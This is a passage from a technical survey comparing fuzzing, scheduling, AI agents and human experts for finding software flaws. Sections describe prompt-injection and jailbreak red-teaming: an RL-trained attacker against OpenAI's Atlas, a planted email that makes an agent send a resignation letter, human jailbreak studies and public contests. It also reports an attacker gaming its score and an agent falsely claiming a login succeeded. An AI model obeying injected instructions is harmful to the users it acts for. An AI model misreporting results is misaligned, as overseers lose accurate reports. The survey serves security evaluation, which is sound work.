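| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The numbers count findings, meaning runs that triggered a warning rule. The detailed definition's much better average comes entirely from seed 42. Without that seed, both definitions average exactly 1.75.

Nearly all the study's other comparisons used only seed 42. For example, the number of findings fell from 16 to 1 when the researchers added rewards for apparent progress, and they conclude that such rewards are harmful. One seed is a weak basis for a general rule, since other seeds gave between 0 and 4 findings without the added rewards. When the researchers combined all their improvements, the agent made no tool calls, possibly because of a fault in the set-up.

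Between 70% and 90% of the findings were false positives. A rule might fire because the agent deleted a file, even though no hidden instruction had told it to. Bhatt and colleagues counted an attack as verified only if the agent read an injected instruction and successfully carried out a dangerous operation immediately afterwards. This stricter oracle left 13 attacks across all the runs, but it would miss an attack in which the instruction takes effect ten steps later.

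In separate runs, the team used up to 100 copies of the agent search, each with its own random seed and 60 seconds to run. The number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 copies, while the number of attacks kept growing and reached 54. More copies mostly found the same weaknesses again. But the detector distinguishes only a handful of types, so the plateau doesn't prove that nothing else was left to find. When the team added a filter for suspicious text, only one type got through, however many copies it ran.

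The study's table comparing Go-Explore with manual testing, random fuzzing and static analysis can't show that Go-Explore is better, because the researchers didn't run the alternatives and used typical results from other publications. The tested version of GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in July 2024, and agents in late 2026 use far more capable ones. The warning about random seeds is still useful for testing newer agents, but the attack counts aren't.

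### The attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an automated attacker that writes prompt injections against the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Before finalizing an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this trace to revise the draft, and can repeat the process several times.

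The trace shows an attacker how far a failed attempt got, which a pass or fail result doesn't. If the agent ignores an instruction on step 12, the attacker can see why and change that part of the attack. Outside testers don't have this advantage because OpenAI doesn't publish the agent's full reasoning.

In one failure, the attacker had placed an email containing instructions in a simulated inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The failure required both the email's arrival and a later, ordinary task that made the agent read it.

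According to OpenAI, the attacker caused failures that unfolded over tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that the company's human testers had missed. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. But the company published no success rates, costs or comparison with a simpler search, so outsiders can't judge how much the reinforcement learning contributed. The new agent may also remain vulnerable to variations of these attacks, as KataGo did after it was trained against known attacks. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

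### Acting on an outdated page

Unlike prompt injection, some agent failures depend on when the agent reads something. The gap between check and use is the clearest example of such a timing-dependent vulnerability. Jiang and colleagues define this failure by what an action refers to, which can change before the action takes effect. In the earlier ticket example, "click Buy" means paying $500 when the agent looks at the page but $700 when the click arrives.

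Agents that work from screenshots have a long gap between taking a screenshot and acting on it. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured this gap on ten desktop tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Suppose a site changes a price once a minute at a random moment. With a gap of 6.51 seconds, the change falls inside the gap in about 11% of purchases, and a tester needs 27 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a gap of 0.13 seconds, the tester needs about 1,400 runs for the same chance.

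It is more efficient to control when the page changes, as Jiang and colleagues did. Each of their test pages has its own oracle, such as "do not buy at $700". A tester can go further and prepare three versions of a page, in which the price changes to $700 before the agent looks at it, between the look and the purchase, or after the purchase. If the agent buys at $700 only in the second version, timing is the cause. If it also does so in the first, it has misunderstood the task.

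Jiang and colleagues also tested a fix, a program that watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. They added it to one agent framework and ran each of their 14 cases ten times. Without the program, the agent failed in every case, and a written warning to be careful about changing pages made no difference. With the program, no case failed. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds.

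This result covers one framework, and cancelling an action counts as success even though the user still has no ticket. On a site whose advertisements refresh constantly, the agent might repeatedly stop unnecessarily.

Xu's version for desktop agents compares the screen and the open windows just before each click. It caught all 180 changes that affected windows or the visible screen, with no false alarms. But it caught almost none of the changes that altered what a button does without altering how the page looks, because it checks only the screen and the windows.

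Finding these gaps in advance is harder than guarding against them. Lilienthal and Hong had a language model read the descriptions of an agent's tools and mark pairs in which the second tool relies on something the first has checked. This method identified 25% of the vulnerable tasks from reference sequences of tool calls, and 14% from sequences the agent planned itself. The descriptions don't include the user's request, which is often the only way to tell whether an outdated value matters. Together with two other defences, the method reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks out of 66.

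None of these defences removes the gap, because checking the page and acting on it remain separate operations. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent send an action together with a condition, such as "buy this ticket only if it still costs at most $600". The browser would test the condition and perform the action as one indivisible step. The two withdrawals from one account needed the same repair. A ticket site would still have to check the price on its own server, since the page in the browser may be out of date.

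## Human experts and red teams

A programmer reviewing the ticket site's code can spot the outdated-price bug without running anything. The code reads the price, does some other work and then charges the card. This is correct only if the price doesn't change in between. Expert reviewers look for assumptions like this one, which programmers rarely write down.

### Reading code for assumptions about order

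A reviewer looking at the two withdrawals would notice that the new balance depends on an earlier read, and ask how another thread could change the balance between that read and the write. They would then test this by pausing one withdrawal after the read and running the other, much as MAccConc does with kernel threads. In the study by Gong, Lin and colleagues, developers found about two-thirds of the kernel bugs manually, partly through work of this kind.

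Reviewers also collect warning signs from old bugs. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* draws one from a race condition in Linux's packet sockets. If a thread can sleep while it holds a lock, the gap just after it releases the lock becomes predictable and a tester can lengthen it, so the gap can matter even if it is normally very short.

Reviewers make assumptions too. In *Smashing the state machine* (2023), James Kettle describes a website that asked users to choose a role after logging in. Kettle tried to reach an application without choosing a role, failed, and concluded that the site was secure. In fact, the site gave every new session administrator rights and removed them when the browser loaded the role page, so a user who never loaded that page kept them. Kettle had assumed that loading a page changes nothing. He found the flaw by luck and searched through logs for hours to work out the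 cause.

### How an old puzzle became a test

The same flaw could occur within a single request if a login briefly granted administrator rights and then removed them. Kettle says that "with race conditions, everything is multi-step", because one request can take the server through several hidden states, often lasting about a millisecond, and a second request can arrive during one of them. Testers usually assume that a server handles each request in one indivisible step.

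The idea grew out of a 2016 bug report that Kettle couldn't explain. Another researcher had accidentally confirmed a random email address on Facebook, and it took two months to find out why. If a user changed their address to two different ones at the same moment, Facebook could send one email containing the confirmation codes for both.

Seven years later, Kettle built a test for such flaws that makes 20 to 30 requests reach a server at almost the same time, regardless of network delays. When he sent batches of 20 from Melbourne to Dublin, the first and last requests started running a median of 1 millisecond apart, compared with 4 milliseconds for the previous technique. On one real flaw, the new test succeeded after about 30 seconds, while the previous technique took more than two hours.

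The test also needs an oracle, a way to tell that something went wrong, because these flaws rarely crash anything. Kettle first sends the requests a few seconds apart, then sends them together and looks for any difference. On GitLab, a site for sharing code, six identical invitations sent separately produced six success messages and one email. Sent together, they produced one success message, five errors and two emails. The errors looked reasonable, and Kettle would have ignored them without the first run.

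That clue led to a more serious flaw in how GitLab confirmed email addresses. GitLab sent the confirmation to an address it had already read, but wrote the message using a later read of the database. A second request could change the database between the two reads, so the confirmation for one address could go to another. GitLab fixed the flaw in January 2023 and rated it medium severity. Kettle would have rated it high, because he later found that it also exposed other people's invitations to projects. The test could reveal the strange emails, but a person had to work out what an attacker could do with them.

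Kettle added the test to a free tool so other testers can use it. They still have to choose which requests to combine, since trying every combination on a large website is impractical. Kettle looks for pairs that change the same record. Each of his findings still took hours of mostly manual work, whereas his other research often uses automation to test tens of thousands of sites. On one site, the conflicting requests could be 20 minutes apart because the site processed changes later in batches, and the only clue was an odd email.

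Kettle recommends this approach even to testers who have the source code, because he finds race conditions extremely hard to identify by reading it. That advice may be out of date for AI agents, because the agent that Bajaj and colleagues used on CVE-2026-31419 used the source code to choose what to test and confirmed the cause of the crash without human help.

### Testing a chatbot by hand

A red team testing a chatbot looks for assumptions about what users will say, and must organise the work so that the results are meaningful. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one such exercise at Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for them. Nearly all the red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. They all received the same training, and at least six worked on each defence. Their goal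 was to get a model to comply with each of 240 HarmBench requests that it should refuse.

Each request went through several people:

1. The first red teamer had 30 minutes to talk to the model, with no limit on the number of messages, and then rated the result.
2. If the attack had only partly worked, a second red teamer started again without seeing the first conversation.
3. A reviewer checked every attack rated as fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked that attempt.
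4. GPT-4o made a final check of the attacks that the reviewers had accepted.

Against three open-source defences, human attackers had a success rate 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Their successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% needed more than one turn.

The automated attacks had only one turn, so the gap reflects both human skill and longer conversations. Up to three people could also attempt each request. Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that people are better, and say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more. The study tested all the defences on a small model from 2024, and automated attacks have since come to use multiple turns, as those in *MT-JailBench* do. The study is now mainly useful as an example of careful grading.

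It also shows the limits of general experience. In a separate test on specialised biology, the red teamers, who had no technical background in the subject, struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. Even after Li and colleagues removed the time limit, the success rate was lower than on HarmBench.

### Public contests

A contest replaces a small trained team with a large group of volunteers competing for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Participants tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules, either in conversation or through prompt injection. The organisers concealed the models' names. The paper reports 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000, or about one in 30, succeeded.

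That ratio is a poor measure of how safe the agents were. A contest mixes experts with beginners, and some participants submit the same idea hundreds of times. The successful attacks are more useful because developers can rerun them on later models.

A follow-up contest focused on prompt injection. Gray Swan, the company that organised it, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark the organisers built from 2,679 of the successful attacks, covering 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. They took at most nine attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, so that the easiest targets wouldn't dominate. They published the testing software but kept most of the attacks private.

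Contests like this have since become routine. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan ran further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. A three-week contest with large prizes now covers agents as companies deploy them.

### People against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

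Nasr and colleagues ran a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, and the overall winner received $8,000. Software checked whether each attack had worked, and human judges handled appeals.

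The automated opponent was a search program that works much like a mutation fuzzer. A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, and another scores the results. People and the program faced 29 of the same scenarios:

| Attacker | Scenarios with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, one run per scenario | 69% |
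| Two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

In the first row, a scenario counts as beaten if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The program had a single run of at most 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to help it considerably. The best individual succeeded in only about two more scenarios than the program, and participants didn't put equal effort into every scenario. The trial is good evidence that a crowd finds failures that one automated run misses, but not that a typical expert does.

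The study also tested a reinforcement-learning attacker, but mostly against defences that the human participants didn't face, so the results don't show whether it is better or worse than people. It succeeded on 98% of requests against one jailbreak defence and 100% against another. During training, it also learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exposed no real weakness in the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand.

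The contest also shows how hard human results are to repeat. On one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini model, while 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard was in place. A filter that blocks suspicious text shouldn't make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

### Is automation more successful?

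Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found what looks like the opposite. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with 30 challenges that involve getting language models to reveal secrets or break their rules. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

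Users chose their own method, so those who wrote programs may simply have been more skilled or more determined. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who used automation from the number, timing and content of the requests. They classed any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up quickly usually counted as manual failures. The two language models used to classify less obvious sessions often gave different results, with one labelling 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

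The automated group also includes people who used both methods on the same challenge. They succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. Users may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, so this difference doesn't show that human involvement lowers the success rate.

Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The automated times come mostly from harder challenges, because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

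Part of automation's advantage comes from making more attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. On a different challenge, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a game. It can make sense for a person to find a promising approach and a program to try variations of it.

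Reading harmful replies for hours can also wear people down. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red teaming with content moderation, in which workers identify and remove harmful material. It argues that automation should protect testers' well-being and expertise instead of replacing their judgement. It notes that red teaming has no standard measure of success.

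### Ten professionals and an AI agent

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a trial on a working university network of about 8,000 machines, reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system and report its weaknesses. The team recruited ten professionals through referrals and professional communities, gave them the same instructions, and paid each a flat $2,000 for at least ten hours of work. The AI agents received the same kind of computer as the professionals, and only the first ten hours of the agents' work counted.

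Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, with 8 severity points for a critical flaw and 1 for a minor observation. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one model to direct several others and checks findings before submitting them. The table shows some of the results.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | about $60 |
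| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18.21 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | about $60 |

ARTEMIS came second overall, but that version cost almost as much per hour as the $60 assumed for a professional. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. The $60 rate is based on an average US salary, while the participants received up to $200 an hour. The professionals made 69 valid findings, including duplicates. For ten hours of work each, that is about $87 per finding at $60 an hour, or $290 at $200 an hour. The more expensive version of ARTEMIS made nine valid findings for about $66 each. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the researchers who watched them throughout and could stop them at any time.

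False reports are another problem. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings, but ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the mistake immediately.

The best professionals tended to follow up a weakness to see where it led, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. On one system, ARTEMIS reported two minor configuration problems but missed a critical flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through the graphical interface. This suggests that ARTEMIS is weak at finding multi-step vulnerabilities, although its difficulty with graphical interfaces also played a part. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that every professional missed because modern browsers refused to open its page. ARTEMIS could also investigate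 up to eight leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

Ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Penetration tests usually last one to two weeks. The university's staff also knew about this test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. None of the flaws that Lin and colleagues describe in detail depends on timing, so the trial gives no direct evidence about race conditions. The agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which later models outperform.

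Two papers study people and AI agents in security contests. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) puts the cost of running an agent called CAI on 54 challenges at $109, compared with $17,218 for human experts at about $49 an hour. The paper promotes CAI, and its figures leave out the work of checking false reports, because a contest challenge has a known answer that proves success. Even so, the paper concludes that the agent matched people's speed but not their strategic reasoning. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) finds that people often hold back a joint effort because they give the AI poor instructions and have gaps in their own knowledge.

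### An intern's first kernel race

A beginner with an AI model can now find race conditions that used to require years of specialised experience. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) is an intern's account of finding CVE-2026-53264, a race condition in the Linux network packet scheduler. The intern had no kernel experience before the internship, but began it by studying bugs that others had already found.

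The flaw is a use-after-free bug caused by two pieces of code that protect the same data in different ways. One looks up a shared object under a lightweight lock, while the other can free that object without waiting for current readers to finish. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the fix makes the kernel wait before freeing the memory.

The intern used AI to find the flaw, write a test that made a sanitizer report it, and trigger the race more reliably. The account describes the AI as quick to try ideas but weak in reasoning, with clear blind spots, and calls human judgement crucial, "especially when fine-tuning". This is stronger evidence that a person was needed to make the race repeatable than that one was needed to find it. An AI system called KyleBot had independently reported the same bug, which was two to three years old. The intern wasn't surprised, because AI had found the bug without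 much extra context.

Like Kettle, the intern then used one bug to find others. A search for the same mistake turned up another exploitable flaw in the kernel's performance-monitoring code. The intern still regretted not studying the kernel's internals more closely, because detailed knowledge helps a person think of places the AI has overlooked.

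## Coverage, cost, scaling and expertise compared

Each cell of the table gives one earlier finding. The findings come from different programs and experiments, so the columns can't rank the methods.

| Method | Coverage | Cost | Scaling | Required expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation fuzzing of traces | State feedback added 0.01% to AFLNet's branch coverage | AFLNet runs about 20 traces a second, Nyx-Net up to 300 times as many | 20 message types give 3.2 million traces of length five and 10 trillion of length ten | A harness, code that splits messages and a clean-up script |
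| Controlled scheduling | Reached all 168 event orders in a small program; stress testing reached at most 20% | PCT slows programs by a factor of two to three | PCT guarantees a chance of only 1 in 36 million per run for a depth-2 bug in Firefox | Existing tests can be enough: Fray found 18 bugs with 2,664 of them |
| Automata learning | Inferred 6 to 16 states per TLS implementation | 6 minutes to over 8 hours per implementation | Ruling out five hidden states can take 3.2 million sequences per known state | An alphabet and a translator, which one protocol's implementations can share |
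| Reinforcement learning | Q-learning was the only scheduler to find all 15 known bugs at least once | About seven times slower than a random walk | The scheduler learns from scratch on each new program | A definition of state: extra data raised one result from 1 session to 31 and cut another from 34 to 2 |
| Language-model agents | REINS found 48 of 52 known concurrency bugs | About $1,280 in model fees per Linux flaw | 2,308 candidates from 7% of the Linux kernel in 12 hours | An intern new to the kernel found a race with AI help |
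| Human experts | Developers found 56 of the 85 kernel concurrency bugs whose discovery researchers could trace | $87 to $290 per valid finding in a university trial | One professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it | Red teamers with no technical background in biology struggled with biology requests |

### Three kinds of coverage

Code coverage is the easiest kind of coverage to measure, because a program has a fixed number of lines and branches. Suppose a developer tests a bank's withdrawal code by withdrawing $80 from an account that holds $100, then trying to withdraw another $80. The bank pays the first time and refuses the second, so the test runs every line and both outcomes of the balance check, which gives 100% code coverage. But the two requests never overlapped, and the bank would pay twice in 18 of the 20 possible interleavings.

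State coverage counts the states or transitions that tests have reached. Nobody knows how many states a real server has, so testers can't turn this count into a percentage. The count also depends on how a tool labels states. On OpenSSH, AFLNet's very large increase in recorded transitions brought no gain in branch coverage.

The number of possible interleavings is known for short threads, but it is far too large to test them all, so tools measure coverage of something smaller, such as the order of each pair of conflicting memory accesses. Even full coverage of these pairs can miss a race.

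Suppose the account holds $200, so both withdrawals should succeed. One test runs A then B, and another runs B then A. Three pairs of accesses can conflict: A's read with B's write, B's read with A's write, and the two writes. Together, the tests cover both orders of every pair. But the failure occurs only when A's read comes before B's write and B's read comes before A's write in the same run. Both threads then record a balance of $120, although only $40 should remain. SegFuzz tracks groups of up to four accesses to catch failures like this.

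*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites evidence that a fuzzer tends to find more bugs as it explores more code. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, point to studies in which higher coverage did not reliably lead to finding more bugs. Coverage is therefore better for spotting untested code than for choosing between tools.

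### The chance that the next test shows something new

A tester also has to decide when to stop. The Good-Turing estimate can help:

```
chance of something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / tests run
```

If a fuzzer has run a million tests and seen five behaviours exactly once, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new behaviour is 5 in a million, or one new behaviour per 200,000 tests. At AFLNet's speed, 200,000 tests take almost three hours. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used this estimation method on German naval ciphers, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, and *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing.

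It works because any of the million tests could have come last. Five of them each showed a behaviour that no other test did, so any of those five would have shown something new in last place. The next test therefore has about a five-in-a-million chance of showing something new.

This reasoning assumes that each test shows one behaviour, but a real test runs many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the first test covers 23 pieces. Each piece has then appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability is 23, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's correction counts the tests that contain at least one piece seen exactly once, instead of the pieces.

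The correction cut the median error to a fifth on eight real programs. For the database SQLite, the chance of new coverage fell to 1 in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours. The corrected estimate reached that level after 5.8 hours, but the standard estimate had not reached it after 24 hours.

Unlike those fuzzers, adaptive fuzzers learn from coverage, which biases the standard estimate in the other direction. For example, a coverage-guided fuzzer might need a million tests to get past a login. It then saves and mutates the input that succeeded, so later tests reach the code behind the login far more often. Counts from the first million tests therefore underestimate what the fuzzer can now discover. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) warn in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that an engineer who relies on such an estimate may need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach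 the intended level of risk. One remedy is to keep separate counts for each saved input and weight them by how often the fuzzer picks it.

PCT and random walks avoid this bias because they don't learn from earlier runs. But the estimate covers only the behaviours that the tester counts. If the tester counts lines of code, the estimate can fall almost to zero before any test has produced the double payment, because the double payment runs no new line. The estimate also applies only to the same fuzzer, harness and seed inputs.

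### Cost per test, per candidate and per flaw

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into a one-time set-up cost, a running cost and a handling cost per bug. For language-model agents, the handling cost depends on the number of candidate bugs, because a person or a tool has to reject the false ones.

The cost per test reveals little. AFLNet's tests are cheap but mostly find nothing, while REINS needs few runs but a lot of reasoning.

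*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the other two units. It reports a test of an agent system on 40 flaws from a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The test cost $1,785.60, and the system listed 1,277 candidates and confirmed 36 flaws, which works out to $1.40 per candidate and $49.60 per confirmed flaw. Successful searches averaged $19.40 for changes to a program and $35.20 for whole programs. These averages exclude the searches for the four flaws the system missed, which used more than half of the money.

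Even $49.60 is low for a real search, because Sheng and colleagues told the system which harness and sanitizer could expose each flaw. Sanitizers also confirmed the real flaws automatically. Checking each candidate by hand for 30 minutes, the low end of Elastic's range for assessing a report, would have taken about 640 hours. At $60 an hour, that is about $38,000, over 20 times the cost of running the system. OpenAI's Linux search cost about $526 per candidate, less than half its cost per distinct flaw.

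### Reproducing a known flaw

One way to reduce checking is to generate an input that triggers the suspected flaw. Nong and Cai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models*, built a tool called POVGEN for this. It works in three steps:

1. A language model predicts where the failure will appear, which may be far from the code that developers later patched.
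2. A random walk through a map of the program looks for paths to that place, favouring steps that bring it closer.
3. Two more models work out what conditions an input must meet to follow each path, and write a script that produces such an input. If they fail, a conventional solver for logical conditions tries instead.

Nong and Cai tested POVGEN on 490 known memory flaws. They ran each fuzzer three times, for up to a week each time, and counted a flaw as reproduced if any run triggered it. They ran KLEE, a tool that explores program paths mathematically, under the same limits.

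| Tool | Flaws reproduced | Average time per reproduced flaw |
|---|---|---|
| POVGEN, with the developers' patch | 79.0% | 98 minutes |
| POVGEN, without the patch | 65.1% | – |
| LibFuzzer | 50.2% | 260 minutes |
| AFLGo, aimed at the patched code | 44.5% | 625 minutes |
| AFL++ | 40.6% | 729 minutes |
| KLEE | 2.4% | 1,122 minutes |

The average times for the fuzzers and KLEE include only successes, so each average covers a different set of flaws. Nong and Cai put POVGEN's cost at $0.04 per flaw, but they don't count the cost of time on their own machine, which has four graphics processors. At $1 an hour, 98 minutes of machine time would cost $1.63.

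POVGEN has practical value, as its inputs showed that six published patches were faulty. But a benchmark of known flaws can't measure how well a tool finds new ones. POVGEN started with a description of a real flaw and a working harness. A tester looking for unknown flaws has no description to start from, may be searching a program without any flaws, and has to investigate every false lead. Fuzzers originally found all 490 flaws in the benchmark, so it leaves out any that fuzzers can't reach. None of the benchmark's categories covers race conditions, so the results don't show how POVGEN would handle a flaw that also needs a particular thread order.

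### More machines

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how results change with computing power, using nearly 300 programs and over four years of processor time. They found that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug requires exponentially more machines.

Both results follow if some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose a machine runs a million tests a day, and each bug is half as likely to appear in a test as the one before:

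| Bug | Chance per test | Machines needed to find it in a day, on average | Time those machines need for the first bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 day |
| Second | 1 in 2 million | 2 | 12 hours |
| Third | 1 in 4 million | 4 | 6 hours |
| Tenth | 1 in 512 million | 512 | Under 3 minutes |

When the chance of finding a particular bug is small, running twice as many tests roughly doubles it. But doubling the number of machines makes it feasible to find only one more bug on this list.

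Böhme and Falk estimated that 512 machines would have needed less than a minute to crash the same programs that one machine crashed in almost six hours. They divided the times in existing results by the number of machines, without running the extra machines. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, so real machines would do worse.

The exponential growth in effort also depends on how uneven the probabilities of finding each bug are. It would not apply if all bugs were equally likely to be found, or if only one remained. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) reports that bugs in continuously fuzzed projects often appear in bursts, so a few months without new bugs don't prove that a fuzzer has found all it can.

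Timing-dependent bugs can take even more runs to find, because each extra ordering constraint divides PCT's guaranteed minimum chance of finding the bug in a run by the number of steps. But replaying a saved interleaving takes only one run.

### Do language-model agents escape the exponential cost?

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the search for flaws mathematically, using one number for how fast a searcher starts and another for how much harder each flaw is to find than the last. In the model, a simple mutation fuzzer stops finding flaws after a few months, while more creative searchers still find them after ten years. But the model assumes this difference in creativity, so it can't show that agents have this advantage.

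The old FFmpeg flaw is evidence that agents search differently from random mutation, because a flaw that mutation almost never triggers can be easy to spot in the code. Agents therefore find different flaws easy or hard, but their costs could still rise exponentially as they move on to harder ones.

OpenAI's October search of Linux cost 2.4 times as much as its July search and found 5.7 times as many flaws. The October search used a different model, so this improvement may not mean that agents avoid the exponential cost. FuzzingBrain V2's spending on the four flaws it missed suggests that the hardest flaws are also expensive for agents.

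To test whether agents face the same exponential growth in required budget as fuzzers, researchers could keep the model, instructions and program version fixed and repeat the search with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the budget. The growth is exponential if each doubling adds about the same number of distinct confirmed flaws. If each doubling instead roughly doubles the total, agents have avoided that growth over the tested range. Researchers could also repeat the search ten times at one budget. If most flaws appear in only one of the ten runs, many more probably remain, by the same logic as the Good-Turing estimate.

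### What people still have to supply

A fuzzer needs a harness and seed inputs, automata learning needs an alphabet and a translator, and reinforcement learning needs a reward and a definition of state. All three need an oracle to detect failures that don't cause a crash.

Models can now write much of this. Sheng and colleagues describe a Unicode library whose existing harness tested only a function that allocates its own sufficiently large output buffer. A variant that writes to a buffer supplied by the caller had a flaw. FuzzingBrain V2 wrote a harness that gave this variant very small buffers and confirmed an overflow within 12 minutes. Models have also written annotations for fuzzers and implemented a network protocol, as described earlier.

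The oracle is harder to delegate, because somebody who knows the rules of the business still has to confirm it.

### Agents and fuzzers together

FuzzingBrain V2 combines several methods. Agents divide the program into features, list suspicious places in the code, filter the list and write inputs to test what remains. A targeted fuzzer runs those inputs and mutates the ones that fail while the agent works on its next attempt. Another fuzzer searches the whole program in the background, starting from inputs that agents wrote. Sheng and colleagues removed one part at a time:

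| Version | Flaws found, out of 40 | Minutes per find, program changes | Minutes per find, whole programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 | 24 | 31 |
| Without the filter | 30 | 38 | Most searches timed out |
| Without division into features | 29 | 12 | 48 |
| Without feedback from running the program | 28 | 25 | 27 |
| Without the targeted fuzzer | 19 | 2 | 2 |

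The background fuzzer reached 21 of the 36 flaws first, but removing it lowered the total found by only one. It mainly saved time by finding easy flaws before the agents had to. The agents helped most with hard flaws. Of the 12 that Sheng and colleagues classed as hard, the full system found nine, the version without feedback found one, and the version without the targeted fuzzer found none.

The last row probably exaggerates the value of mutation. The targeted fuzzer also runs the agents' own inputs, so removing it also removes the system's normal way of testing their guesses.

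These results provide little evidence about timing-dependent flaws, because Sheng and colleagues count a flaw only if one input crashes the program on every run, which rules out most race conditions. The system also can't handle flaws that need several separate inputs, such as one request that corrupts the server's state and a normal request that then crashes it. A controlled scheduler or sequence fuzzer would have to cover these cases.

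### Faults that make comparisons unreliable

Luck alone can produce large differences between runs. Liu and colleagues ran one fuzzer, AFL++, on one program 20 times for 23 hours each, and it found between 1 and 13 distinct bugs. If each tool were run only once, two identical fuzzers could therefore appear to differ by a factor of 13. Earlier studies used from 1 to 40 runs. Liu and colleagues suggest more than 20 runs of over 12 hours each. The Go-Explore study had the same problem because it relied mostly on one random seed.

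Liu and colleagues also tried copying a fuzzer's state whenever it found a bug, then continuing from that state in several branches. This found one known flaw in all 20 runs, compared with none of 20 without branching, using the same total computing time. Missing a flaw in 20 runs therefore doesn't show that fuzzing can't find it.

Unequal budgets are harder to spot. FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 competition flaws and the winning team found 29, but the teams had to divide their effort among many combinations of harness and sanitizer. FuzzingBrain V2 was given the combination to use and ran newer models. In the contest between people and a program by Nasr and colleagues, hundreds of people took part, while the program had one run per scenario.

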